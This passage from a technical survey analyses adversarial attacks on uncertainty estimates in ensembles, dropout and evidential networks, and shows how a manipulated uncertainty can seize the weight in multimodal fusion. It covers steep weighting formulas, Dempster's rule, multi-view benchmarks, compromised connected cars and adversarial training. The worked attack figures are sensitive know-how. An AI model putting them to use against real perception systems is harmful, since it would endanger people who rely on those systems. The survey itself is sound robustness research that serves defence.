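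Feng and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, but ACE's results suggest that one step was too few. For MobileNetV2 with dropout variance, increasing the step tenfold to 0.05 reduced AURC from 624 to 445. A larger step can do less damage only if it overshoots, since a gradient points the right way only near the image where the attacker computed it. An attack that recomputed the gradient along the way would probably have narrowed the ensembles' lead at small budgets too.

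Dropout also samples new masks on every pass, whereas an ensemble's members are fixed. Ledda and colleagues optimised each perturbation on the same five networks they later used to measure the variance. For dropout, they averaged 30 random passes at each step and then measured the variance on 100 passes. The perturbation could therefore exploit peculiarities of the five members, but for dropout it had to work on masks that the attacker had never sampled. This may well explain much of the hundredfold gap. To check, one could attack four members and measure their disagreement with a fifth that the attacker hasn't seen. The attack on the ensemble also needed less computation, with 750 gradient computations per image (150 steps on five networks) against 4,500 for dropout.

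Dropout may have done so little on ImageNet because of where it sits in the network. Galil and El-Yaniv used the standard PyTorch versions of VGG16 and MobileNetV2, which have dropout only in the last few layers. All 30 passes therefore share every convolutional layer, and a perturbation that corrupts the output of those layers affects every pass. The CIFAR-10 networks had dropout after each layer, so their passes could differ much more.

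The perturbation budget at which damage begins depends on the dataset. Galil and El-Yaniv also ran ACE on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with the softmax score as its confidence. At ε = 0.0005, AURC times 1,000 rose from 6.5 to 16.1, which is 5% of the way to its worst possible value of about 200. The single ImageNet network's AURC rose 39% of the way to its worst value at the same budget. By ε = 0.005, the CIFAR-10 network had reached 175, or 87% of the way. An ensemble's advantage might therefore last to somewhat larger budgets on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but the 2021 study didn't test an ensemble on CIFAR-10.

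### Ranking and variance as fusion weights

The studies also measured different things, which is the most important difference for sensor fusion. An attack that divided every variance by 10,000 would leave the ranking, and so AURC, unchanged, but the 2023 measurements would show a collapse. The test with CIFAR-100 images also used a ranking, but the attacker perturbed only the unfamiliar images, so their place in the ranking depended on how far their uncertainty fell compared with that of the unperturbed images.

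A modest difference in logits can produce a hundredfold difference in variance. Far from the decision boundary, the less likely of two classes has a probability of about e^(−z), where z is the gap between their logits. Raising z by 2.3 in every ensemble member makes that probability ten times smaller in each, so its standard deviation across members also shrinks tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. The same shift raises a confidence of 0.99 only to 0.999.

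That difference would barely affect a system that averages streams by softmax confidence, but in one that weights them by inverse variance, it would multiply the camera's weight relative to the other streams by 100. Suppose the lidar's network reports a variance of 0.0001. An attacked camera with the same variance gets half the weight, while one with a variance of 0.000001 gets 99%. If the lidar's variance were 0.01, the attacked camera would get 99% of the weight in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so the attacker would control the decision either way. For inverse-variance systems, the 2023 result is the more relevant of the two, and it favours networks trained with dropout in every layer. However, these networks protect the fused decision only if the other stream's variance is fairly low.

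### Why the members fail together

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal an attack only if they respond to it differently. The best evidence of how differently they respond comes from Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box experiments, in which ACE's perturbations had to transfer from substitute networks to the victim.

| Victim | Substitutes | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
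|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | Ten other ResNet50s | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| Five ResNet50s | Other ResNet50s | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 |
| Five ResNet50s | EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |

At ε = 0.005, the transferred perturbations did 76% as much damage to the single network as a white-box attack. Against the ensemble, they did 47% as much when the substitutes had the same architecture and 26% when they did not, so part of the common weakness comes from sharing an architecture. But perturbations from substitutes with different architectures still nearly tripled the ensemble's AURC, so some of the weakness must come from something else the networks share, most obviously the training images.

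These results are also the strongest evidence for ensembles. With substitutes of the same architecture, an ensemble of five networks had an AURC of 279, compared with 437 for a single network, at a budget large enough for the perturbation to survive in an image file. Dropout helped less at the same budget, reducing AURC from 237 to 213 for MobileNetV2 and from 208 to 189 for VGG16, and 30 passes were no better than ten. An ensemble seems to offer partial protection when the attacker cannot obtain its members.

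Ensemble members can also agree for reasons unrelated to an attack. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that an ensemble's disagreement can depend on the training procedure rather than on what the model doesn't know. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two labels is likely in some region, and the training data don't reveal the result. The best possible prediction there is 50:50. If training works well enough, every member finds that prediction and the disagreement vanishes, although no member has learned how the coin fell. In an experiment with eight small networks, the correct mutual information was 0.368, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

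Predictive entropy would still be high in that example, so only a system that relied on variance or mutual information would treat the prediction as reliable.

Young's other theorem covers models with more parameters than the data can pin down. For a linear model with random starting weights of standard deviation α, trained until it fits noiseless data exactly, the ensemble's variance at input x is

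α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions the training data don't cover. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so each member keeps its random starting values there. Doubling α quadruples the variance without any change in the data. With 60 parameters, 20 training examples and 256 members, measured variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Young ran no attacks, but the formula implies that an attacker must shrink Px to a tenth of its length to cut this variance a hundredfold, which takes the same perturbation whatever the value of α. The variance left after an attack is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the starting variances are comparable, as they were for the ensembles and the dropout-trained networks in the 2023 study. Image ensembles probably fall between the cases covered by the two theorems, because training changes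 their starting weights but does not bring all members to one ideal predictor.

How much the members differ also depends on the kind of network. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, by passing messages between neighbouring points. On classification tasks, an ensemble of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20% more on standard vision benchmarks. An ensemble of ten gave almost the same result. The members' predictions were too similar, which Vieira and colleagues link to the way message passing smooths out differences between neighbours.

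In predicting traffic speeds, the ensemble of graph networks had a worse log loss (2.39) than a baseline that predicted the same distribution everywhere (1.37). Its uncertainty was low across almost the whole map even on unperturbed inputs, so an attacker would have found very little disagreement between its members to remove. The comparison with vision suggests that camera networks disagree more before an attack, but a designer should measure the disagreement in a particular system before relying on it.

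### The 2022 attack on unfamiliar inputs

Another test seems at first to favour ensembles. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) perturbed images from outside the training data to make networks more confident about them. The attack resembles the stabilising attack, except that it updates its target at each step to match the model's current prediction. Networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given house numbers. The system rejected any prediction with confidence below 0.9.

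Zeng and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with three single-network methods. DUQ measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class. DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method rejected. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 for letters (about 26 brightness levels) and 0.016 for house numbers (about 4).

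| Method | Letters, clean | Letters, attacked | House numbers, clean | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

The ensemble lost only ten percentage points on the house numbers (or 14, because the paper also gives its score under attack as 39%). But it had already accepted 47% of them with a confidence of at least 0.9 before the attack. SNGP had accepted only 10%, so its score could fall much further.

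The ensemble also seems to have faced a weaker attack. The table captions mention ten iterations, but Zeng and colleagues write that they attacked the ensembles in a single step, to match the one-step method they had used to train some of them. The results at larger budgets support this. On house numbers, the ensemble's rejection rate rose to 59% at 8 levels and 76% at 16, well above its rate without an attack, while DUQ's fell to 13% and then 4%. An attack that gets weaker as its budget grows has almost certainly overshot, as ACE did at its largest step. The figures show that one step can raise an ensemble's confidence in unfamiliar images, but not that an ensemble resists better than the other methods.

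The 2023 test with CIFAR-100 images is better evidence here, because it attacked both the ensemble and dropout with 150 steps. Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, but with only ten steps. Small perturbations spoiled DUQ's ranking, but larger ones never reduced the accuracy on accepted images to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that some unfamiliar images are hard to move close to any class centre.

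### How evidential networks compare

Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 study included an evidential network. The 2020 test by Kopetzki and colleagues comes closest to a comparison. It included both DDNet, the single network trained to imitate an ensemble, and the evidential network EvNet. On CIFAR-10, under a label attack of radius 0.2, DDNet's certainty was a better guide than EvNet's to whether a prediction was right, but at a radius of 1.0 neither network's was useful.

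DDNet's advantage did not carry over to the electric motor readings, where a radius of 0.1 cut its score from 99.7 to 11.9 and EvNet's from 99.9 to 22.9. DDNet is also an imperfect stand-in for an ensemble. It reproduces the members' predictions on training images, but an attacker has to fool only one network, and there are no gradients from other members to cancel that network's gradients.

In 2026, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compared an evidential method with six others under a common protocol, but all were ways of training networks on attacked images, so it did not compare evidential networks with ensembles and dropout. A fair test would attack all three using the same images, budget and number of steps, and report the uncertainty values as well as their ranking. For the ensemble, it should also include an attacker without access to some of the members, because ensembles have done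 best in that setting.

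## What happens when a manipulated uncertainty sets the fusion weight?

The damage depends on how far the attacker can move the uncertainty estimate and on the formula that converts it into a fusion weight. When an attack makes one stream's uncertainty falsely low, some formulas barely change that stream's weight, while others give it nearly all the weight. In experiments on attacked fusion systems, accuracy often falls by more than half. Part of that fall would happen under any weights, because the attacked stream also predicts the wrong class.

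### Four formulas for the weight

The mildest formula makes the weight proportional to the softmax score. With K classes, the score lies between 1/K and 1, so one stream can have at most K times the weight of another. An attacker who raises a stream's score from 0.9 to 0.999 increases its weight by only 11%.

Several recent systems divide by an uncertainty that the network predicts. *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) weights text, video and audio by 1/σ, where σ is a predicted standard deviation. MambaFusion, the 3D detector described earlier, uses 1/σ². *URMF* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which detects sarcasm in illustrated posts, uses exp(1/σ²). If an attack lowers a stream's predicted variance from 0.2 to 0.02, 1/σ rises by a factor of 3.2, 1/σ² by a factor of 10, and exp(1/σ²) by a factor of about 3.5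 × 10¹⁹, from e⁵ to e⁵⁰.

Three streams and two classes are enough to show what this does to a decision. Suppose every stream starts with a confidence of 0.9 in the right class and a variance of 0.2. An attacker then makes one of them give the wrong class a probability of 0.999 with a variance of 0.02, and the system averages the three streams' probabilities. (The figures are invented.)

| Weight | Attacked stream's share | Fused probability of the wrong class |
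|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Confidence | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 1/σ | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 1/σ² | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| exp(1/σ²) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fused prediction follows the two unattacked streams under the first two formulas and the attacked stream under the other three. The deception and sarcasm detectors apply their weights to features rather than probabilities, so only the middle column applies to them. In URMF, a share near zero effectively replaces the other stream's features with zeros.

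The formulas also differ when the attacker wants to reduce a stream's influence. With two classes, an underconfidence attack can lower a stream's confidence from 0.9 to no less than 0.5, which cuts its share from 0.33 to 0.22. Under 1/σ² weighting, raising the stream's variance tenfold cuts its share to 0.05. In the earlier example of a traffic cone that only the camera detected, the system using 1/σ² would be much more likely to miss the cone.

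A formula's steepness in practice depends on the range of values the network outputs. Zheng and colleagues train σ to match each stream's log loss. If the match were perfect, σ would be 0.105 for a stream that assigned the true class a probability of 0.9, and 0.001 for one that assigned it 0.999. Even the 1/σ weights would then differ about a hundredfold. With exp(1/σ²), halving a variance of 0.2 multiplies the weight by 148, but halving a variance of 1 multiplies it by only 2.7, which is close to the doubling that 1/σ² would give. URMF's training includes a mild penalty that pulls the variances towards 1, so the steepness depends on how well the penalty works.

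These weights can improve accuracy only modestly on clean data. When Wang and colleagues removed the uncertainty weighting from URMF, its accuracy on one sarcasm benchmark fell from 87.8% to 86.4%. On another benchmark, URMF's accuracy was 95.0% on clean data and 94.8% when they replaced some of the images with noise. That test involved no attack, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the exponential.

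### Dempster's rule with two streams

Evidential systems have no separate weight. TMC (trusted multi-view classification), the system by Han and colleagues, relies on the reduced form of Dempster's rule mentioned earlier. Suppose the first stream has beliefs a_k and vacuity u, and the second has beliefs b_k and vacuity v. Each set sums to 1, so if we multiply every part of the first by every part of the second, the products also sum to 1. The rule sorts them into three groups:

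- Products in which both streams support class k (a_k b_k), or one supports it and the other has no opinion (a_k v and b_k u), count towards class k.
- The product in which neither has an opinion (uv) counts towards the fused vacuity.
- Products in which the streams support different classes add up to the conflict, C = Σ_{i≠j} a_i b_j, and the rule discards them.

Dividing what remains by 1 − C makes it sum to 1 again:

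fused belief in k = (a_k b_k + a_k v + b_k u) / (1 − C)

fused vacuity = uv / (1 − C)

Suppose there are two classes and an unattacked stream has evidence (8, 0). Its Dirichlet strength is 10, so its beliefs are 0.8 and 0 and its vacuity is 0.2. An attacked stream with evidence (0, 8) has beliefs 0 and 0.8 and the same vacuity. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the divisor is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the attacker raises the evidence to (0, 98), the attacked stream's belief in the second class rises to 0.98 and its vacuity falls to 0.02. The conflict rises to 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, and the divisor falls to 0.216.

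| Attacked stream's evidence | Fused belief, right class | Fused belief, wrong class | Fused vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| (0, 98) | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

In the first row, two streams flatly contradict each other, yet the fused vacuity is lower than the 0.2 that each reports alone. The conflict does have some effect, since two streams that agreed would have brought the vacuity down to 0.04. But Han and colleagues prove that adding a stream never raises the vacuity, which they present as an advantage. It also means that an attacker's stream can contradict the honest one without making the system less certain than the honest stream was by itself.

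The rule becomes simpler when written in terms of evidence. If the streams have e_k and f_k units for class k, the fused evidence g_k satisfies

1 + g_k/K = (1 + e_k/K)(1 + f_k/K)

When two streams support different classes, each class's product has one factor equal to 1, so the class with more evidence wins. Each additional stream adds another factor. Two unattacked streams with 8 units each give the right class a product of 5 × 5 = 25, so an attacked stream needs more than 48 units to outweigh them. If evidence is the exponential of the logit, going from 8 units to 48 takes a logit shift of only 1.8, or about 0.9 brightness levels in the linear classifier used earlier. Going from 8 to 98 takes a shift of 2.5, or about 1.3 levels. Both figures assume the attacker has already turned the stream to the wrong class.

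ECML, a 2024 method designed for conflicting streams, averages the evidence instead. In the example above, (8, 0) and (0, 98) average to (4, 49). This gives beliefs of 0.07 and 0.89 and a vacuity of 0.04, almost the same as the result from Dempster's rule. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, show that the fused vacuity is the harmonic mean of the streams' vacuities, so two streams with low vacuity always give a result with low vacuity, however much they disagree.

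They also point out that ECML averages streams in pairs, so the result depends on their order. With three streams, the last gets half the weight and the first two get a quarter each. If the other two streams have 8 units of evidence each, an attacker who controls the last stream needs just over 8 units to win, while one who controls the first needs more than 24.

The proposed remedy gives every stream equal weight and discounts those that conflict. The degree of conflict is the distance between two streams' class probabilities, multiplied by the product of their certainties (1 minus the vacuity). For streams with evidence (8, 0) and (0, 98), it is about 0.70. A discount factor η then multiplies a stream's beliefs and moves the remainder to its vacuity. If η were 0.3 for both streams, the fused beliefs would be 0.12 and 0.15 and the vacuity 0.73. The wrong class still leads, but the fused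 result is now highly uncertain. This makes it harder for an attacker to cause a confident error, but lets the attacker make the system abstain on any input where one unmanipulated stream is available. With only two streams, the rule cannot identify which one was manipulated.

### Six datasets with one attacked stream

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of such systems in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*. They trained eight fusion methods on six multi-view datasets, five times each, and attacked one randomly chosen view of every test example with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. TMC, ETMC (a version of TMC with an extra stream built from all the others), ECML and TMNR are evidential, and the other four methods use other measures of uncertainty or confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

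| Method | PIE | Scene | Leaves | NUS-WIDE | MSRC | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 91.9 → 17.8 | 67.7 → 18.2 | 86.8 → 21.0 | 35.7 → 15.4 | 92.4 → 72.4 | 95.4 → 31.3 |
| ETMC | 93.8 → 40.3 | 71.6 → 13.5 | 98.4 → 73.4 | 35.6 → 16.7 | 90.5 → 83.8 | 96.2 → 74.9 |
| ECML | 93.7 → 41.6 | 73.2 → 6.7 | 94.6 → 54.4 | 41.2 → 16.8 | 92.4 → 80.0 | 95.2 → 18.3 |
| TMNR | 89.7 → 73.7 | 66.2 → 25.9 | 89.3 → 27.9 | 36.8 → 16.7 | 90.0 → 76.2 | 94.3 → 42.6 |
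| QMF | 88.8 → 18.8 | 65.2 → 7.5 | 95.2 → 22.8 | 42.3 → 10.8 | 94.8 → 70.0 | 98.8 → 15.6 |
| PDF | 90.9 → 11.3 | 69.6 → 11.3 | 98.0 → 5.9 | 43.8 → 11.6 | 93.3 → 59.5 | 98.9 → 15.3 |
| MMD | 94.4 → 11.2 | 65.7 → 4.5 | 69.1 → 0.6 | 28.2 → 0.2 | 98.1 → 38.1 | 9.6 → 4.2 |
| DUANets | 90.6 → 0.6 | 51.1 → 1.1 | 84.7 → 0.4 | 29.4 → 1.6 | 77.6 → 2.9 | 90.5 → 1.7 |

Every method lost accuracy on every dataset, although the other views were untouched. On PIE, a set of 680 photographs of 68 people's faces, ECML's accuracy fell by more than half under attack, yet its uncertainty was markedly lower than on clean inputs. The attack targeted only the label, so a perturbation also optimized to increase evidence could presumably have lowered the uncertainty further.

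The table doesn't reliably show which method is safest. Results under attack varied widely between runs, with standard deviations on PIE of 12.2 points for TMC, 19.4 for ETMC and 9.9 for ECML. TMNR's 27.9% on Leaves has a standard deviation of 31.6 points. The ranking also changes between datasets. ECML did much better than TMC on PIE and Leaves, but clearly worse on Scene and Fashion. The mean results therefore don't support a general preference for either averaging evidence or Dempster's rule.

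How an attack on a single view would correspond to an attack on a real sensor is also unclear. The three views of a PIE photograph are its pixel intensities and two sets of texture measurements computed from the same image. Changing the photograph would change all three, so an attacker who changes only one must already have access to the system's internal data. A budget of 8/255 means eight brightness levels for a pixel, but has no such meaning for a texture measurement. Single-view attacks would be more realistic if the views came from separate sensors, such as a camera and a lidar.

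Wang and colleagues also built a defence, RDML, which trains an evidence network on clean and attacked inputs. It uses that network to separate each view's features into clean and suspect ones, repairs the suspect ones, and then scales the resulting features according to their evidence. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 89.0% on PIE, 48.7% on Scene and 87.3% on Leaves. Without the scaling step, accuracy fell only to 87.8%, 48.2% and 86.1%, drops well within the variation between runs. Leaving out the separation step cut accuracy on PIE to 5.4%. Cleaning the features evidently provided most of the protection, and weighting them by evidence added very little.

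Training the existing fusion methods on attacked inputs had inconsistent effects. It raised PDF's accuracy from 11.3% to 49.9% on PIE and ECML's from 18.3% to 90.7% on Fashion, but lowered ETMC's from 40.3% to 1.5% on PIE, about the accuracy of guessing at random among 68 people.

### How much of the loss comes from the weights?

The 2025 study can't show whether manipulated weights cause extra errors, because none of its methods gives the views equal weight. An attack on one view raises the score of a wrong class in that view, and some of that increase would carry through even a plain average. The missing control would be easy to run. It would fuse the same perturbed inputs with three sets of weights: those the system computes for them, equal weights, and those it computed for the clean inputs. Any extra errors with the first set would come from the manipulated weights.

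Fusion without uncertainty weights is not safe either. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked three-stream systems one stream at a time. One system was an object detector for KITTI, a driving dataset, which used a camera image and depth maps from lidar and stereo cameras. It joined the streams' features and passed them through a small network, without using uncertainty. Ten PGD steps with a budget of 16/256 on a single stream made such models fail, and under attack a three-stream model was not always better than a one-stream model. Some of the losses in the multi-view table would therefore probably have occurred with any ordinary fusion.

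*Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PDF method in the table, derives an upper bound on a fused system's error on new data. The bound contains the covariance between each stream's weight and its own loss, and it is tighter when that covariance is negative, meaning that a stream gets less weight when its predictions are bad. Fixed weights have zero covariance, so an attack that makes a stream both wrong and certain, which turns the covariance positive, makes the bound looser than it would be with fixed weights. A looser bound doesn't prove that the error is higher, but the argument for adaptive weights depends on the negative covariance that the attack reverses.

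PDF itself has fairly mild weights, but it still fell to 11.3% on PIE. For each stream it predicts the probability of the true class, adds a term for how poorly the other streams perform, and puts the sums through a softmax. Each sum lies between 0 and 2, so with two streams no weight can exceed e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. But this cap achieves little because the weights multiply the streams' logits, which have no limit. If the attacked stream's logits favour the wrong class by 12 and the unattacked stream's favour the right class by 4, the wrong class wins unless the attacked stream's weight is below 0.25. A stream with such confident logits is unlikely to get so little weight. Averaging probabilities, as in the three-stream example, avoids this problem because a probability can't exceed 1.

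*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) compares confidence weights with equal ones, under failures instead of attacks. It degrades one stream at a time in three two-stream systems: Reddit posts with data about their authors, a Kyiv news channel with its readers' reactions, and film-review videos with speech as one stream and sound and vision as the other. When the text failed on Reddit, the error was 0.45 with either weighting. Across all the tests, the two matched to three decimal places. Shakhovska and colleagues' explanation is that a failed stream's confidence stays high, so confidence weighting still gives it a large weight.

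The exact match may have a simpler explanation. With two streams and two classes, weighting by confidence gives the same decision as a plain average. If the streams disagree, with confidences of 0.5 + d₁ and 0.5 + d₂, a plain average follows the first whenever d₁ > d₂, and a weighted average follows it whenever w₁d₁ > w₂d₂. These conditions are equivalent if the weight rises with confidence. The Reddit and Kyiv tasks both have two classes, so if "confidence" there means the larger class probability, the two methods must have identical error rates.

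The same argument covers weights based on entropy, because with two classes entropy depends only on confidence. It doesn't cover ensemble variance or vacuity, which can change while the average probability stays the same. It also fails with more than two streams or classes, where the choice of formula and an attack on the uncertainty both matter.

The experiment does show that something other than confidence can identify a failed stream. Shakhovska and colleagues also weighted each stream by how far its recent inputs had drifted from the inputs they had checked it on, and by a measure of its confidence. This cut the Reddit error from 0.45 to 0.31 when the text failed. It could not help when the only competent stream failed, as the text did for the Kyiv channel. A perturbation of a few brightness levels on a single image would probably cause much less drift than a broken sensor.

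Yang and colleagues compare the streams with one another instead. They train a network to detect which stream, if any, has features inconsistent with the others, then give most weight to a fusion that excludes that stream. They computed their attacks against the complete system, including this network, and on object detection the defence still beat earlier ones by 19.7 to 48.2 percentage points. Its weights depend on agreement between streams, so an attacked stream has to look consistent with the others as well as certain. The approach suits three streams better than two, because with two, either could be the inconsistent one.

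### Uncertainties on different scales

Comparing two uncertainties to set a weight makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, argue that there is no reason to expect this of separately trained evidential streams. As explained earlier, training does little to fix the total evidence of even one network, so two streams can end up on different scales. In a small experiment, they fed the same features to networks of different depths and got clearly different uncertainties. On a dataset of object photographs, views with the same uncertainty differed in accuracy.

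This affects how difficult an attack is. Suppose a camera's network typically produces 80 units of evidence and a lidar's network 8, although both are right equally often. Under Dempster's rule, the camera's label already prevails whenever the two directly conflict, so an attacker only has to change that label while keeping most of the camera's usual evidence. Someone attacking the lidar would have to increase its evidence more than tenfold to override the camera. The designer may not know that the camera is a much more attractive target, because accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal it.

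Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious fix for mismatched scales, recalibrating each stream on held-out data, and also tried rescaling each stream's evidence. Their method, TMUR, in which a separate network sets the weights using all the views, was still 0.91 percentage points more accurate on average than the best of these variants. This small gap suggests that mismatched scales do limited harm on clean inputs, or that TMUR's weights fix only part of the problem.

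Larger changes of scale reduce accuracy more. Another test multiplied every view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99. On LandUse, a dataset of aerial photographs, the accuracy of FUML, a recent evidential method, fell from 76.6% in the ordinary test to 45.4% and 42.1% in two runs with rescaled features. TMUR's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 64.0% and 65.2%. This confirms that the magnitude of a view's features can disrupt the fusion even if their pattern stays the same, although random rescaling isn't an attack and a twentyfold reduction would be easy to notice.

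TMUR's weights correlated at 0.78 with each component network's overall accuracy, but only at 0.18 with whether that component was right about a particular example. So TMUR mostly learned which components are good on average, which a fixed weight could do as well. This may make it more secure, since a weight that hardly varies between inputs gives an attacker less to manipulate. But the weighting network takes every view as input, so perturbing one view can in principle change the weights of all of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

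### Cars that report their own confidence

When vehicles share perception data, an attacker may not need to deceive a sensor. In Where2comm, a system for connected cars, each car computes a confidence map of how informative each location is for detecting objects. The car uses this map to decide which parts of its features to send, and the receiving car multiplies its fusion weights by the sender's map. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, point out that a compromised car can therefore influence both whether its false data reach the receiving car and how much weight they get.

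They demonstrate this with an existing attack called Pretend Benign. The attacker has white-box access to the shared model and changes the features its own car sends, within a budget, over ten gradient steps. The attack divides the scene into regions by comparing the confidence of the receiving car, the attacking car and the fused result:

1. Where the cars clearly see the same objects, it keeps the detections nearly intact, so that the sender looks trustworthy.
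2. Where there are real objects that the receiver sees poorly, it lowers their scores so that the receiver misses them.
3. Where the receiver has little evidence of anything, it raises the scores to create objects that don't exist.

The receiver most needs help in the second and third kinds of region, and this is also where Where2comm is most likely to request and use another car's data. He and colleagues tested the attack on OPV2V, a simulated dataset in which two to seven cars share lidar features. They measured average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, and counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Where2comm scored 0.91 without an attack, and a single attacking car degraded detection significantly.

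The GLST defence multiplies each sender's weight by a trust score that the receiving car computes itself. The score combines how far a sender's features are from everyone else's, how far they deviate in regions where the receiver's uncertainty is high, and how well their spatial pattern matches the receiver's own. Earlier defences relied on only one such comparison, and several attackers could defeat them by resembling one another. With four attackers, GLST kept an average precision of 0.69 at a looser overlap threshold of 0.3, where average precision without an attack must be at least 0.91. The trust score limits the damage, but the receiver still has to use other cars' data in places where its own view is too poor to check them.

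## Does robust training protect the uncertainty as well as the label?

Robust training partly protects the uncertainty estimates. Attackers seem less able to change the confidence of networks trained on attacked images, at least with perturbations of the size used in training. But some networks that resist label attacks well are still easy to make overconfident, and much of the evidence for robust training comes from attacks that target only the label.

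### What the training loss rewards

Adversarial training, the usual defence against label attacks, makes the attack part of the training. Ledda and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with δ inside the budget ε

The inner maximisation is the attack. For each training image x with label y, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on those perturbed images. The perturbations change as the network changes.

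Robust training usually minimises the loss −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the true class. This protects some of the confidence as well as the label. If a perturbation lowers p_y from 0.9 to 0.55, the predicted label stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60, so training penalises the drop.

Raising p_y lowers this loss, so the inner attack never searches for a perturbation that takes it from 0.6 to 0.99. Training also doesn't directly reduce false confidence in unfamiliar objects, because their images have no correct label and don't appear in the training data. The uniform logit shifts described earlier change an evidential network's total evidence but leave a loss on probabilities unchanged.

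### A theorem for two classes

In 2024, Ledda and colleagues argued that training against label attacks also secures the uncertainty, without any special defence. For underconfidence attacks, they reason that with two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't push an input to the boundary can't maximise its entropy either. Overconfidence attacks move inputs away from the boundary, so they need a separate argument.

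That argument is a theorem, which assumes two classes, unlimited training data and a training process that has reached equilibrium. Let z be the true probability of class A for some input. Ordinary training would make the network report exactly z. Now suppose an attacker can shift the reported probability by β in either direction. If the network reports q on the clean input, adversarial training minimises

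−z ln(q − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − q − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = z − β(2z − 1)

For β between 0 and 0.5, q is closer to 0.5 than z is, unless z is 0.5. An adversarially trained network therefore has higher entropy on clean inputs, so an attacker must reduce it by more to reach a given value.

Suppose z is 0.95 and β is 0.2. The network reports 0.77, and an attacker can move this to anything from 0.57 to 0.97. The label stays the same throughout this range, but the confidence can fall almost to 0.5 or rise slightly above the true probability. The theorem guarantees only the confidence before an attack. How far an attack can move it depends on β, which the theorem takes as given, so only experiments can show how large β is.

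### Twenty-three robust networks

Ledda and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist label attacks. For 8,000 test images from each dataset, they used 150 PGD steps to raise the entropy and another 150 to lower it, then measured the gap between the two results, called the uncertainty span. The perturbation budget was 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

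The average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the highest possible entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. For ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. An attacker could thus move the entropy across 15 to 40% of its range on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 33% on ImageNet. (These figures leave out one CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.15, because its design obstructs gradient attacks and makes the result unreliable.)

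The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is ordinary networks subjected to the same attacks. For that comparison, the paper cites its authors' 2023 attacks on undefended networks.

Across the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with reliable results, those with higher accuracy under label attacks tended to have a smaller span, but the rank correlation was only about 0.44. The network with the smallest span had the third-lowest accuracy under attack, at 52.5%, while the one with the largest span had 63.9%.

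A small span isn't necessarily good, either. A network that gave the same uncertainty for every input would have a span of zero, but its uncertainty estimates would be useless. The network with a span of 0.34 classified 85.7% of clean images correctly, but its average confidence was about 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

Underconfidence gives these networks some protection, as the theorem suggests. After the overconfidence attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident on average, none by more than 6 points. On ImageNet, four of the eight were overconfident by 12 to 28 points. The most overconfident of these had been almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, so it had no underconfidence to offset the attack.

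Six of the CIFAR-10 networks also had to tell 8,000 familiar images from 800 unfamiliar ones, either pictures from other classes in CIFAR-100 or handwritten digits. The attacks had a budget of 8 levels and lowered the entropy only for the unfamiliar images. Each row below is one network, and the scores give the chance that it is less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

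| Accuracy under label attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.7% | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| 67.7% | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
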